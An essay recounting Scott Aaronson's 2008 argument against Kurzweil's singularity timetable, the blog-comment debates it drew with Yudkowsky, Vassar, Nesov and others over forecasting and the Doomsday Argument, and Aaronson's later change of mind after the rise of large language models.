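# Scott Aaronson's "The Singularity Is Far": the 2008 case against near-term human-level AI and how he came to change his mind

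## Kurzweil's forecast and Aaronson's answer

In his 2008 blog post "The Singularity Is Far", the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he did not expect human-level artificial intelligence, or the larger upheaval that futurists call the singularity, for a very long time. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted the singularity for around 2045. Aaronson made a good part of his case in his replies to many of the post's 113 comments. Years later, he retracted the forecast in *On being wrong about AI*.

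In 2008 Aaronson worked on quantum complexity theory, the study of which problems quantum computers could solve quickly. He also had some experience in AI. He had programmed for Cornell's robot soccer team and started at Berkeley in machine learning, and he thought he would probably still be working on AI if he had not been drawn to quantum computing.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Aaronson used the word more narrowly. When a commenter objected that any singularity would be a moving target, he agreed, and added that he had been talking about overcoming mortality and misery by means such as uploading (copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer). Human-level AI, a machine that can do the intellectual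 work a person can do, falls short of that, because a world could have such machines and still have plenty of death and misery.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Kurzweil bases his case on measurements. He plotted transistor density, the cost of DNA sequencing, the number of Internet hosts and many other quantities on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant factor per year appears as a straight line, and many of the plots were straight. He argued that people miss exponential growth because a short stretch of the curve looks straight on an ordinary scale too, so they extend it at its present slope. In 1990, for example, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some thought the whole job would take a century, but it was finished by 2003.

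The obvious objection is that nothing in a finite world grows exponentially for ever, and that every such curve is the early part of a sigmoid, which later levels off. Kurzweil knew this, as Aaronson said. He argued that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, as one stretch of a longer fall in the price of computing that began before transistors existed and should outlast them. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he accepted that a forecaster may extend an exponential only after checking that new methods are available to continue it and will not themselves run out. The limits he recognised were physical, and he expected growth to continue until intelligence had come close to "saturating" the matter and energy within reach.

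The date itself comes from arithmetic about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) lays out step by step:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's purchases will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
- Kurzweil put one human brain at 10¹⁶ computations per second and rounded the human race up to 10¹⁰ people, so all human brains together also come to 10²⁶.
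- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, and a year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all living human brains.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at that last step. AI Impacts points out that nothing in his argument explains why a factor of a billion should transform the world when parity, a decade or so earlier, should not. Software is a larger gap in the argument. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not sufficient, and he relied on brain scanning to supply working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He thought the resolution of scans was doubling every year. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges who converse by text cannot tell it from a person, by the end of the 2020s. But he never measured the progress of software against that of hardware in years, so his date of 2045 rests on a projection of hardware progress and the hope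 that software would keep up.

### Whether exponential growth can reach a singularity

In the first comment under Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), John Armstrong objected on mathematical grounds that Kurzweil pointed to exponential growth and then announced a singularity, which requires growth faster than exponential. If a quantity W grows at a rate proportional to its size, dW/dt = kW, then W = W₀eᵏᵗ, which has no upper bound but is finite at every time t.

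Aaronson defended the word "singularity". As he understood the idea, civilisation goes through exponential explosions, each of which eventually peters out, and the timescale of the explosions is itself shrinking exponentially. On those assumptions, one might expect a literal singularity. Suppose a quantity doubles in 20 years, then again in 10, then in 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The total time is 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 40 years. After ten doublings, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size, and the infinitely many doublings still to come must fit into the remaining two weeks or so.

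Kurzweil had analyzed this kind of growth himself in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), where he noted that even the modest-looking rule dW/dt = W² leads to a singularity. Its solution is W = 1/(T − t), where T is the date when W becomes infinite. W is 1/40 forty years before T, 1/20 twenty years before, and 1/10 ten years before, as in the example above.

Shrinking doubling times produce a singularity in the mathematical sense only if they shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Suppose the doublings take 20, 10, 6⅔ and 5 years, continuing as 20 divided by each successive whole number. Their sum grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity at any finite date. A double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, behaves in roughly this way, and Kurzweil believed his data showed one. Aaronson's second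 assumption is therefore ambiguous, because the timescale could shrink by a constant factor with each doubling, which produces a mathematical singularity, or with each decade, which does not.

Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy. In 2006 he wrote that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outsider can hardly see, and not a point of infinity. Armstrong was right about exponentials, but his objection does not refute the forecast. Aaronson thought much the same. He was willing to keep the terminology because ordinary exponentials, extended by a century, would already have spectacular consequences. He thought the error was "extreme technological optimism".

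Kurzweil held that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The critic Michael Bess replies in *Appendix L* that nothing physical can keep doubling indefinitely. Kurzweil would agree, but he and his critics disagree about the point at which growth will slow, and the mathematics of growth cannot settle that question.

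### What Aaronson granted and what he denied

Aaronson did not object to the future Kurzweil wanted. He would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that freed the world from loneliness, disease and death at the risk of making life banal. He saw nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, which people had been doing for at least 10,000 years. He thought that if machines pressed for their rights "with originality, humor, and wit", people would have to grant them, even if the machines then made humans obsolete. He also accepted that a singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humanity lasted long enough.

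Aaronson rejected Kurzweil's timetable. He wrote that if forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say that human-level AI seemed to him "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". He was also not at all convinced that the singularity was near, "where 'near' means before 2045, or even 2300".

Someone could accept Aaronson's claim about AI without accepting his claim about the singularity, or the reverse. If human-level AI came early but its inventions did little for mortality, he would have been wrong about AI and right about the singularity as he defined it. Brain science might conceivably deliver uploading while AI programming still lagged, in which case he would have been wrong only about the singularity. His claim about AI was also the stronger of the two, because he gave an estimate, though reluctantly, whereas he said only that he wasn't persuaded about the singularity. In the comments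 he described the estimate as a probabilistic guess, not knowledge of how hard AI is. The post gives five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the singularity, and the guess about AI comes at the end of the fifth, which concerns his limited experience of AI research.

Aaronson changed the wording of his estimate during the thread, after objections from Michael Vassar, who had co-written a paper on the dangers of nanotechnology. Vassar could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of slog, and essentially none that had taken millennia. He also thought the estimate fit poorly with another passage, in which Aaronson warned that distant goals tend to turn out, for unforeseen reasons, to be the wrong goals. Aaronson responded by adding a parenthesis about "the obvious potential for black swans along the way", meaning unforeseen events that change the terms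 of a question. He explained that the phrase had been in his first draft and that he had cut it for fear of confusing people. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the estimate without the phrase in his Overcoming Bias reply, *Aaronson on Singularity*, which is consistent with the phrase having been added later.

Aaronson told Vassar that AI looked like a slog of centuries or millennia *assuming* no black swans, and that this was "far from a safe assumption". Read strictly, this is an estimate of how long AI would take if research continued as it was going in 2008, not of how likely it was to continue that way. The condition makes the estimate harder to refute, but also much less useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare. Elsewhere in the thread, Aaronson dropped the condition and said he believed the singularity was many centuries off.

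### The dispute over slowing progress

Aaronson's timetable reflected a different reading of recent history from Kurzweil's. Kurzweil saw a steady advance with occasional setbacks, while Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" that malice and stupidity might undo at any time. When Vassar pressed him, Aaronson predicted that, by most measures, the twenty-first century would see much less technological change than the twentieth. Many aspects of civilisation seemed to him to be approaching the right-hand side of a sigmoid at best and of a bell curve at worst.

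His main evidence was that the average American's daily life had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000. Transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" in the later period. Even the exceptions showed signs of slowing. Single processor cores had almost stopped getting faster, so further gains would have to come from running many cores in parallel, which helps less with many problems. "Stagnation and retreat" had followed the Moon landings, and he was not sure that anyone could still put a person on the Moon. He believed that world oil output was peaking "right about now" and that flights between continents might become a luxury again.

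Other writers had the same impression. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) argued that the inventions of his lifetime had changed life far less than earlier ones had. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) made the same point about medicine, arguing that nothing from recent decades of biotechnology compares with penicillin or the Pill.

Vassar found Aaronson's position defensible but disputed the history. He said that life expectancy worldwide had risen faster in the later half-century. In the West, it had also risen much faster for people who had already reached the age of 5, and still more so for those who had reached 10 or 20. Counting from age 5 excludes the gains from saving infants, which made up much of the earlier rise in life expectancy at birth. Income per person had also grown faster, especially outside the rich countries, although total output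 in the rich countries had grown more slowly. He added that, because of television, computers and new kinds of jobs, the typical working-age American spent three-quarters of the waking day quite differently from fifty years before. He concluded that each recent half-century had brought comparable change to the rich world and rapidly increasing change to the world as a whole. He gave few numbers and no sources, so his answer seriously challenges Aaronson's impression but does not refute it.

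Both men chose their measures, and so did Kurzweil. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, posted on a discussion forum, accuses him of picking technologies that fit his law, and the comments show that different measures can support either side. One commenter notes that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976; another replies that deaths per mile driven have fallen steeply. Hanson agreed with Aaronson about the economy as a whole, saying that most economists saw steady, modest growth. Steady growth of a few per cent a year is still exponential, but its doubling time stays constant, while Kurzweil's larger claims require it to shorten.

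Later figures for computing, Kurzweil's strongest example, support this. Kurzweil reported in 2024 that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Aaronson's remark about single cores therefore does not apply to cost, the measure Kurzweil cared about. But Kurzweil had written in 2005 that computing power was doubling every year, after doubling every two years in mid-century and every three before that. Eighteen years of annual doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000. By 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, so growth was still exponential but had not kept accelerating.

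Aaronson was less accurate about oil. World output passed its 2008 level within a few years and was well above it by the early 2020s, largely because of American shale. He was right that astronauts had not returned to the Moon since 1972, but it is doubtful that this counts against technological progress. Another commenter, Brian Wang, called the landings "political camping trips", and the end of government funding for the flights does not show that the technology had reached the top of a sigmoid.

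Vassar ended by accepting a modified form of the slowdown argument. To him, science seemed to need exponentially growing investment just to keep progress constant, so he thought a serious slowdown could follow in 30 or 40 years, once there were no new populations left to bring into research. Aaronson allowed that none of his examples might matter, since advances in AI or nanotechnology could make everything else irrelevant. That concession considerably weakens the slowdown argument as it applies to AI. Stagnant aircraft speeds are some evidence against a general transformation of human life by 2045, but very little evidence about how long it takes to write an intelligent program.

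## The arguments of 2008 and the replies to them

Aaronson gave five reasons for his position in *The Singularity Is Far*. He argued that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions, that distant goals often turn out to be the wrong ones, and that other people were already doing the worrying. He also thought the Doomsday Argument, which concerns how many people are still to come, was a check on optimism about the far future. Finally, his own time in AI research had given him the impression that the field had very far to go. Slowing progress was not among his reasons. Commenters had most to say about the easier questions and the state of AI research, which bear directly on the timetable.

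### What ignorance allows one to conclude

The reason Aaronson called most important came from his own field. Nobody could yet answer far easier questions that had to come before P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, so he did not work on it. Theoretical computer scientists get used to stating a problem precisely, knowing exactly what would count as a solution, and having no idea how to find one. They learn to look for a smaller question on the way to the large one, and to hedge if someone asks how long the large one will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even the greatest of their predecessors could say little about how far off a proof was.

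That is a good reason to work on something else, but it is weak support for a forecast of centuries or millennia, because it implies that nobody knows enough to make one. Aaronson came close to admitting this in the comments, where he agreed that AI was "a problem so hard that we don't even know how hard it is".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who was already warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made the same point as an objection. Like Aaronson, he didn't trust Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, since that depended on research breakthroughs, which are very hard to time. But he thought Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was difficult and distant. Astronomers understand how to make a star out of hydrogen well enough to be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut, but nobody understood AI that well. A problem feels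 about equally hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. According to Yudkowsky, flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a century before they were achieved and five years before.

Besides calling his estimate only a guess, Aaronson disputed the history. He thought physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a country could build a bomb, but only by turning itself into one large uranium-enrichment factory, as Niels Bohr had put it. They could not foresee that the United States would enter the war and do so. Vassar corrected him, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard that he had just read. According to the book, most physicists still thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible as late as 1939, including Einstein and Fermi.

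The dates support Yudkowsky. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, before Bohr made his remark about the factory. Once physicists knew about fission, they worked out fairly quickly what a bomb would require, but before then they had no way to tell that one was less than seven years away. Aaronson said he did not know what scientists around 1898 had believed about flight, and asked his readers. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. Yudkowsky had picked two inventions that arrived, but fusion power, which has looked a few decades away since the 1950s, also supports his claim that how near or far a breakthrough looks is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

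Aaronson conceded that someone might find the key to AI the next year, but said he might equally be wrong to give low odds to a message from extraterrestrials, a civilisation-ending disease, or Russia or China taking over the world. He could imagine many such upheavals and had no way to assign them probabilities, so he thought all he could do was work on interesting or important things and stay alert to new developments. The comparison isn't quite fair to AI, because thousands of people were trying to build it, while nobody was working to bring about a message from space.

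Aaronson and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in 2009, in a video conversation on Bloggingheads.tv. Volunteers later transcribed it, and MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, announced the transcript in *New Transcript* (2013). Aaronson has recalled saying that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and it might plausibly take thousands of years. When Yudkowsky was incredulous, Aaronson repeated the estimate.

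The phrase has a definite meaning. Someone who expects AI in 100 years, give or take 20, is uncertain about the number of years but confident of its rough size. Now write the waiting time as 10ˣ years and suppose that x could be 1, 2 or 3. Then 10 years, 100 years and 1,000 years are all live options. Aaronson attached no probabilities to them, but they matter a great deal:

| Chance of 10 years | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years | Average wait |
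|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 370 years |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 631 years |

Someone who held the beliefs in the lower row could truthfully say that AI would most likely take a millennium, but would also have to accept a one-in-ten chance of seeing it within a decade. That person could say "for all I know, thousands of years" or "for all I know, ten years" with the same beliefs, and Aaronson mentioned only the longer timescale.

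In the comments on his post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky considered the tenets of the singularity movement as settled as evolution, and that he himself did not. One reader asked what human intelligence could do that computers were unlikely to manage in the next twenty years. Aaronson answered, "Write your comment." Language models could write such comments little more than a decade later.

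### One key or very many

Aaronson suspected most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky lay in the phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, "with a million little keys" that open doors with more little keys behind them. If that is right, it partly answers the charge of ignorance. Nobody can say when a researcher will find one decisive idea, but it is easier to estimate how long a very large number of small ones will take, because the quick discoveries and the slow ones average out.

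Even if AI needs many more discoveries, the wait need not be long. Suppose, with invented figures, that it needs a million small discoveries and that researchers make 1,000 a year. At a constant rate they will need 1,000 years, but if the yearly number doubles every decade, they will need about 61. The argument that AI is many centuries away because it needs many discoveries therefore also assumes that research will not speed up much. Aaronson believed that progress in general was slowing, but he had little evidence that AI research was.

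Aaronson did have some experience of the field. At twelve he tried to write a BASIC program that would pass the Turing test by learning from experience, while obeying Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He wrote a good user interface and a routine for splitting sentences into words, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. At Cornell he worked on robot soccer, and learned a lot about getting robots to pass a ball but little about the nature of intelligence. He came away thinking that AI was making exciting progress but was nowhere near reproducing the results of a billion years of evolution, and he saw no contradiction in this. Enthusiasts and critics both tended to assume that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its final goal within their lifetimes, but he found no support for that in the history of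 science.

A commenter, Peter Sheldrick, gave an earlier example of small successes in AI misleading experts. He quoted the foreword to a computer vision textbook, which recalled that leading AI experts in the 1960s had thought making a computer see was about as hard as a student's summer project. Forty years later, the problem was still unsolved.

William Newman made the best case against the million keys. Judging from the number of genes that seem to control the brain's layout, he guessed that a machine that learns about as well as a baby's brain would be no more complicated to design than the operating system Unix or the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. Such systems take several elegant insights and a lot of tedious work, but in both cases, he said, engineers had a useful version running within about a decade of getting affordable hardware. Mathematicians did take centuries to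 analyse the stability of planetary orbits properly, and some data structures were invented thirty years after they would first have been useful, but he thought such long delays had been rare since the Industrial Revolution.

Newman believed that AI itself fitted the pattern. He asked how often then-current programs for recognising faces or playing backgammon would run well on hardware more than ten years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the raw computing power of the human brain, and on his figures, fairly affordable hardware would match it during the following decade. Newman allowed at most another decade for the design, which led to a date of around 2028.

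His argument changes what has to be designed. Designers would not have to build a million skills separately, because a baby has few of those skills at birth and learns the rest. The genome also puts a rough limit on the size of the initial design, since its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. But a short design may be very hard to find. There are about 10³⁰¹ different programs just 1,000 bits long, and P versus NP concerns the difference between recognising a solution and finding one. The time-machine test also covers only problems that somebody has solved, so it leaves out any whose solution is still centuries away. Newman's estimate of a decade was therefore no more secure than Aaronson's estimate of centuries, but Newman gave a mechanism for his that others could examine. Aaronson did not reply to him in the thread.

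Vassar, who had objected that almost nothing in history had taken millennia of slow work to achieve, conceded that AI might be one of the few goals that take centuries. He suggested that Pascal might have founded the field with his calculating machine, and that it was still not obviously closer to its end than to its beginning. But he regarded nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, as the last stage of precision machining and expected it within decades. He found it hard to believe that brain simulations would come more than a few decades later, given the instruments and hardware nanotechnology would provide. Simulation would avoid the need for the keys, since an engineer could copy a brain without understanding it.

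Aaronson answered by citing an article by the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that machines able to work in the hot, wet environment of the body would have to reinvent molecular biology. Nanotechnologists would then be in the same position as AI researchers, trying to catch up with three billion years of evolution. Vassar replied that the tiny machines could work in a cold vacuum and build larger, cell-sized machines to go into the body. Neither man claimed to have settled the matter, and Aaronson said he was no expert.

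### Whether to prepare early

Two of Aaronson's reasons apply even if the date is unknown. He argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover some unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. He could not say what might make uploading look foolish, but the lack of a known objection counted for less the further ahead one looked. He also asked whether any forecast of the twenty-first century from before 1950 did not now seem mostly quaint. A reader suggested *Anno Domini 2000*, an 1889 novel by Julius Vogel, a former prime minister of New Zealand, which has women in high office, widespread air travel and journalists who send copy to their newspapers by "noiseless telegraph". One good forecast among many bad ones does little to answer Aaronson's question.

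His other reason was comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work they are relatively best at. He thought it was fine for a few people to devote their lives to the singularity, just as a few should to asteroid collisions, and that their work reduced the need for others to do the same. He also asked how anyone could know what preparations to make if the event was many centuries away, or whether those preparations would do more harm than good.

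Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody could be sure human-level AI was many centuries away, and that this uncertainty was reason enough to work on the problem now. With most technologies, he argued, people make mistakes and then correct them, but the first machine to exceed human intelligence might determine everything that came afterwards, including whether people could still correct their mistakes. Aaronson said he understood the argument but doubted that much thinking "at such an early stage" would help. Nesov answered that they did not know it was an early stage. Someone might find a key idea in a year or in five, and no research community properly understood the problem.

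Another commenter, Cody, thought people would get a second chance, because they could destroy a dangerous AI early on and keep the plans until they understood it better. That would work only if they recognised the danger while the AI was still weak enough to destroy.

In 2009 Aaronson said he would find Yudkowsky's obsession sensible on two conditions: the singularity had to be near, and present actions had to have "even a fighting chance" of affecting it in predictable ways. Nesov's argument shows that the first condition is too strict. A ten per cent chance of a catastrophe within a decade would justify a good deal of work, and uncertainty in the exponent leaves room for such a chance. The second condition was the better defence, since in 2008 nobody knew what kind of machine to prepare for. Comparative advantage also remains a sound reason for one quantum theorist to stay with quantum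 theory, provided that enough other people are working on the risk, but Nesov's point about the missing research community was that too few were.

Aaronson ended his post by suggesting that a reasonable first step was to bring the Enlightenment to the 98 per cent of the world that had not yet "gotten the message". Robin Hanson replied at Overcoming Bias that people might prefer that order of events, but they would not be choosing it, and the point was to avoid being "blind-sided by what does in fact happen".

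Hanson also agreed that hand-coded AI seemed very hard and far off, that its arrival would not necessarily end poverty or despotism, and that Aaronson should not be building it. His concern was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. He thought this likely within about half a century. He wanted people planning for poverty, population or the environment to take it into account, though he did not want more people working to bring it about. He thought it deserved more attention than Chinese military dominance or even global warming.

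He gave no calculation for the half-century, so his estimate had no more visible support than Aaronson's. He made a stronger case about ignorance, saying that further study could substantially reduce it and that good academics stayed away mainly because they found the subject silly. Aaronson, he said, could do something valuable by helping to change that. This reverses the argument from comparative advantage, because a respected theorist who took the subject seriously in public could do something that its existing enthusiasts could not.

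### Limits on minds and the Doomsday Argument

Aaronson had "real trouble with" only one part of the singularity, the claim that future AIs would be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond that of dogs. He drew an analogy with models of computation. A finite automaton, which has a fixed amount of memory, cannot even check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long expression match, but a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape to write on, can. According to the Church-Turing thesis, there is no comparable step beyond Turing machines, because they can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed and memory.

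Aaronson inferred that a superhuman mind would be faster than ours but not of a higher kind. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, someone would need about 27 years to follow one day of its reasoning. People could still understand the history such minds made, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

Anna Salamon asked in what sense people are universal computers. With pen, paper and some training, a person can carry out the steps of any program. But one could probably train mice, or engineer microbes, to do the same with a suitable recording device, because some universal systems follow very simple rules. Universality as a criterion would then put mice in the same category as people and superhuman machines. She suggested that intelligence has more to do with how quickly and accurately a system learns, or achieves its goals in a range of environments.

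Aaronson admitted that the analogy was "not all that strong". But he doubted that rats could do universal computation in any interesting sense, and wondered whether anyone could even teach them to recognise when exactly one of two conditions holds. He thought people differed from rats because a person can be given an arbitrary program, such as spending a lifetime hunched over a monitor.

That may well be a real difference between people and rats, but it does not mean that people could understand a much larger mind. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ computations per second. A person doing one computation per second by hand would need more than 300 million years to reproduce a single second of thought, and could do so without understanding any of it. Complexity theory exists because it matters so much whether something possible in principle is also feasible.

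Aaronson also used the Church-Turing thesis to defend his appeal to the Doomsday Argument, which treats our place in the order of human births as evidence about how many people will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion, in a short future, or 200 trillion, in a long one. If you reason as though you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives, your chance of having your own birth number is one in 200 billion in the short future and one in 200 trillion in the long one. The evidence therefore favours the short future by 1,000 to 1. Even someone who began 99 per cent confident of the long future should end up only about 9 per cent confident of it.

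Aaronson knew the standard rebuttals, and after weighing them he took from the argument only "a certain check on futurian optimism". He imagined civilisations all over the universe growing exponentially until they exhausted their planets and died. If each generation is twice the size of the last, the final one contains about half of everyone who has ever lived, so most conscious beings would live near the end of their civilisation's history.

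The calculation depends on the reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself as a random member. Vassar pointed out that nobody thinks the argument requires them to explain why they are not a bacterium. If advanced technology changes people enough to take them out of the class, the series of humans can end without a catastrophe, and the argument is not evidence against a singularity. Aaronson replied that, because of the Church-Turing thesis, he found it hard to put much faster minds in a different class from his own, and he still took the question "why am I not one of them?" seriously.

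Vassar thought it was strange to define a class by universal computation, since the class would include brains the size of Jupiter and leave out many human beings. He also doubted that a singularity would produce large populations, because he thought a few enormous minds were more likely. Aaronson joked in reply that he had felt his brain expand to the size of Jupiter when he learned a theorem in probability.

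The Doomsday Argument doesn't support the idea that the singularity is far under either reference class. Under Aaronson's, it counts against a populous future of thinking machines at any date. Under Vassar's, it counts mildly against a long wait, because at the present rate of about 130 million births a year, another thousand years of ordinary human history would add 130 billion people, more than have lived so far.

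## How and why Aaronson changed his forecast

In 2012 Aaronson still held much the same view as in 2008. In *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, a blog post whose first comments are dated 25 May 2012, he answered a reader who had asked whether an intelligent robot without empathy would become a psychopath. He recommended Yudkowsky's writings on how to make an AI friendly, but added that he didn't think AI had a single "key" and certainly didn't expect anyone to find one soon.

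A commenter objected that Yudkowsky didn't believe this. Aaronson replied that the idea wasn't obviously wrong, and that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, had largely shared it. He thought it explained their disdain for statistical methods, which rely on huge processing power and "gigantic corpora (e.g., the web)" at least as much as on flashes of insight. He said that every year brought stronger evidence that people looking for a single key were on the wrong side of history.

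This is close to a description of how companies later built language models. It is also hard to reconcile with his picture of a million little keys, because a method that improves with more data and faster machines may need few new discoveries. He did not draw that conclusion. When another reader asked about AI that improves itself, he said he could see no barrier to it in the theory of computation; his doubts were about how long it would take.

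In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines when the organisers of a contest announced that it had passed the Turing test. Aaronson thought it was basically another ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that turned people's statements back into questions. But he also thought someone could now build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the Internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and supposed they had a good reason that he didn't know.

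In 2008, Aaronson said that all he could do about unpredictable upheavals was stay alert. In 2014 he had roughly the right idea, but he assumed that specialists had already considered and rejected it. He changed his mind "sometime during the pandemic", when he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent. He later joined OpenAI to work on safety. Meanwhile, people told him that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was only a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by their statistics, and no real advance on the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

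### The retrospective of December 2023

Aaronson wrote *On being wrong about AI* after critics revived the 2009 conversation in which he had told Yudkowsky that AI might take thousands of years. He conceded that he should have given more weight to the prospect of AI transforming civilisation within a decade, then defended his past self.

Aaronson began with the key, the revolutionary discovery that Yudkowsky had seemed to expect. Progress came instead from scaling, in which researchers made neural networks more capable by using more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Aaronson could therefore say that he had been right to doubt the key, although neither man had expected scaling to work so well. But scaling also counts against the idea of a million little keys, because researchers did not have to solve translation, programming and conversation one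 at a time. Much the same training method produced all three.

A commenter signing as Steve E put the defence more neatly, writing "You were wrong for the right reasons. Eliezer was right for the wrong reasons." The second half is unfair to Yudkowsky. His main objection in 2008 was that people who don't know how to build AI cannot infer that it is far away, and this holds whether building it takes one key, a million or a very large network.

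Aaronson also argued that hardly anyone had foreseen the progress of neural networks after about 2012, and that most AI experts had missed it too. Several commenters supported him. Ernie Davis, an AI researcher, wrote that in 2010, in 2016 and even in 2019 he hadn't foreseen the boom. Kurzweil was an exception, but Aaronson had found his forecasts "so absurdly precise" that he doubted any sound method lay behind them.

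Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, shared the doubts about Kurzweil's method but reached a different conclusion. Some of the predictions seemed to him to rest on little more than the hope that another curve would be exponential. But many earlier ones had come true, and Kurzweil's record was certainly better than Norvig's, so Norvig trusted Kurzweil's predictions over his own, and increasingly so as time passed. He gave no count of hits and misses. Still, a good record is some evidence even when the method looks poor, which is a weakness in Aaronson's defence. Kurzweil's record would have justified giving his dates some weight without adopting them.

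Aaronson also argued that, even with hindsight, he knew of no principle from which he should have predicted what happened. Researchers' explanations of why deep learning worked were still not good enough to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, agreed. In 2010 he and his colleagues had thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and it suggested that no methods in the foreseeable future could achieve such progress. Radically new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. He concluded that they had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

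Belkin offers the best evidence in Aaronson's defence, since he shows that a forecaster who consulted the experts would have become more confident of the wrong answer. His second conclusion is less helpful to Aaronson, who had argued in 2008 that AI researchers must catch up with a billion years of evolution. Nobody needed a principle to give the 2014 idea a modest chance. Aaronson had a plausible plan for a much better chatbot and no argument against it, which was reason enough to put the odds at five or ten per cent and ask an expert.

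Aaronson admitted that he had misplaced the burden of proof. When he said that human-level AI might take thousands of years for all he knew, he thought he was being radically uncertain. He still thought he had been right that no trend led reliably to AI by a particular date. But he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from people who predicted that it wouldn't happen. Most of the world, he said, had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. He concluded that uncertainty about what is coming must not lead people "to default, in practice," to assuming that little will change.

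The words "in practice" matter because someone who has no idea whether AI will take ten years or a thousand, and so makes no preparations, behaves exactly like someone who is sure it will take a thousand. Yudkowsky and Nesov had both made much the same argument to Aaronson in 2008. He told Nesov then that he understood it, and later events persuaded him to accept it.

Aaronson found the lesson hard to apply, because anyone who names a particular way the world might change radically will be ridiculed. He wondered whether to admit that he was no forecaster and stop making predictions. That would spare him embarrassment but would not correct the error, since a person who doesn't make forecasts still has to decide what to prepare for.

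In the first comment, Mark Srednicki defended Aaronson's earlier view, writing that radical uncertainty was still the correct position and that he saw no sign of human-level AI being close. He noted that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. As a test, he proposed that an AI find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone.

### From one step in a proof to hundreds of theorems

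In September 2025, Aaronson and Freek Witteveen released the first of his papers in which a key technical step came from AI. It concerned QMA, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check a proof of "yes" that is itself a quantum state. The check may err, but it must accept some proof with probability at least two-thirds if the answer is yes, and no proof with probability above one-third if the answer is no. Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had recently found a way to raise the two-thirds extraordinarily close to 1. Aaronson and Witteveen proved that no method that treats the checking procedure as a black box can do substantially better.

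The difficult step involved a large matrix, or square table of numbers, that varied with a quantity θ. Such a matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that the largest one could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes 2 to this sum, and one of 0.999 contributes 1,000, so the sum becomes enormous when any eigenvalue is very close to 1. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials in θ of limited degree, and mathematicians have good tools for proving limits on how such functions behave.

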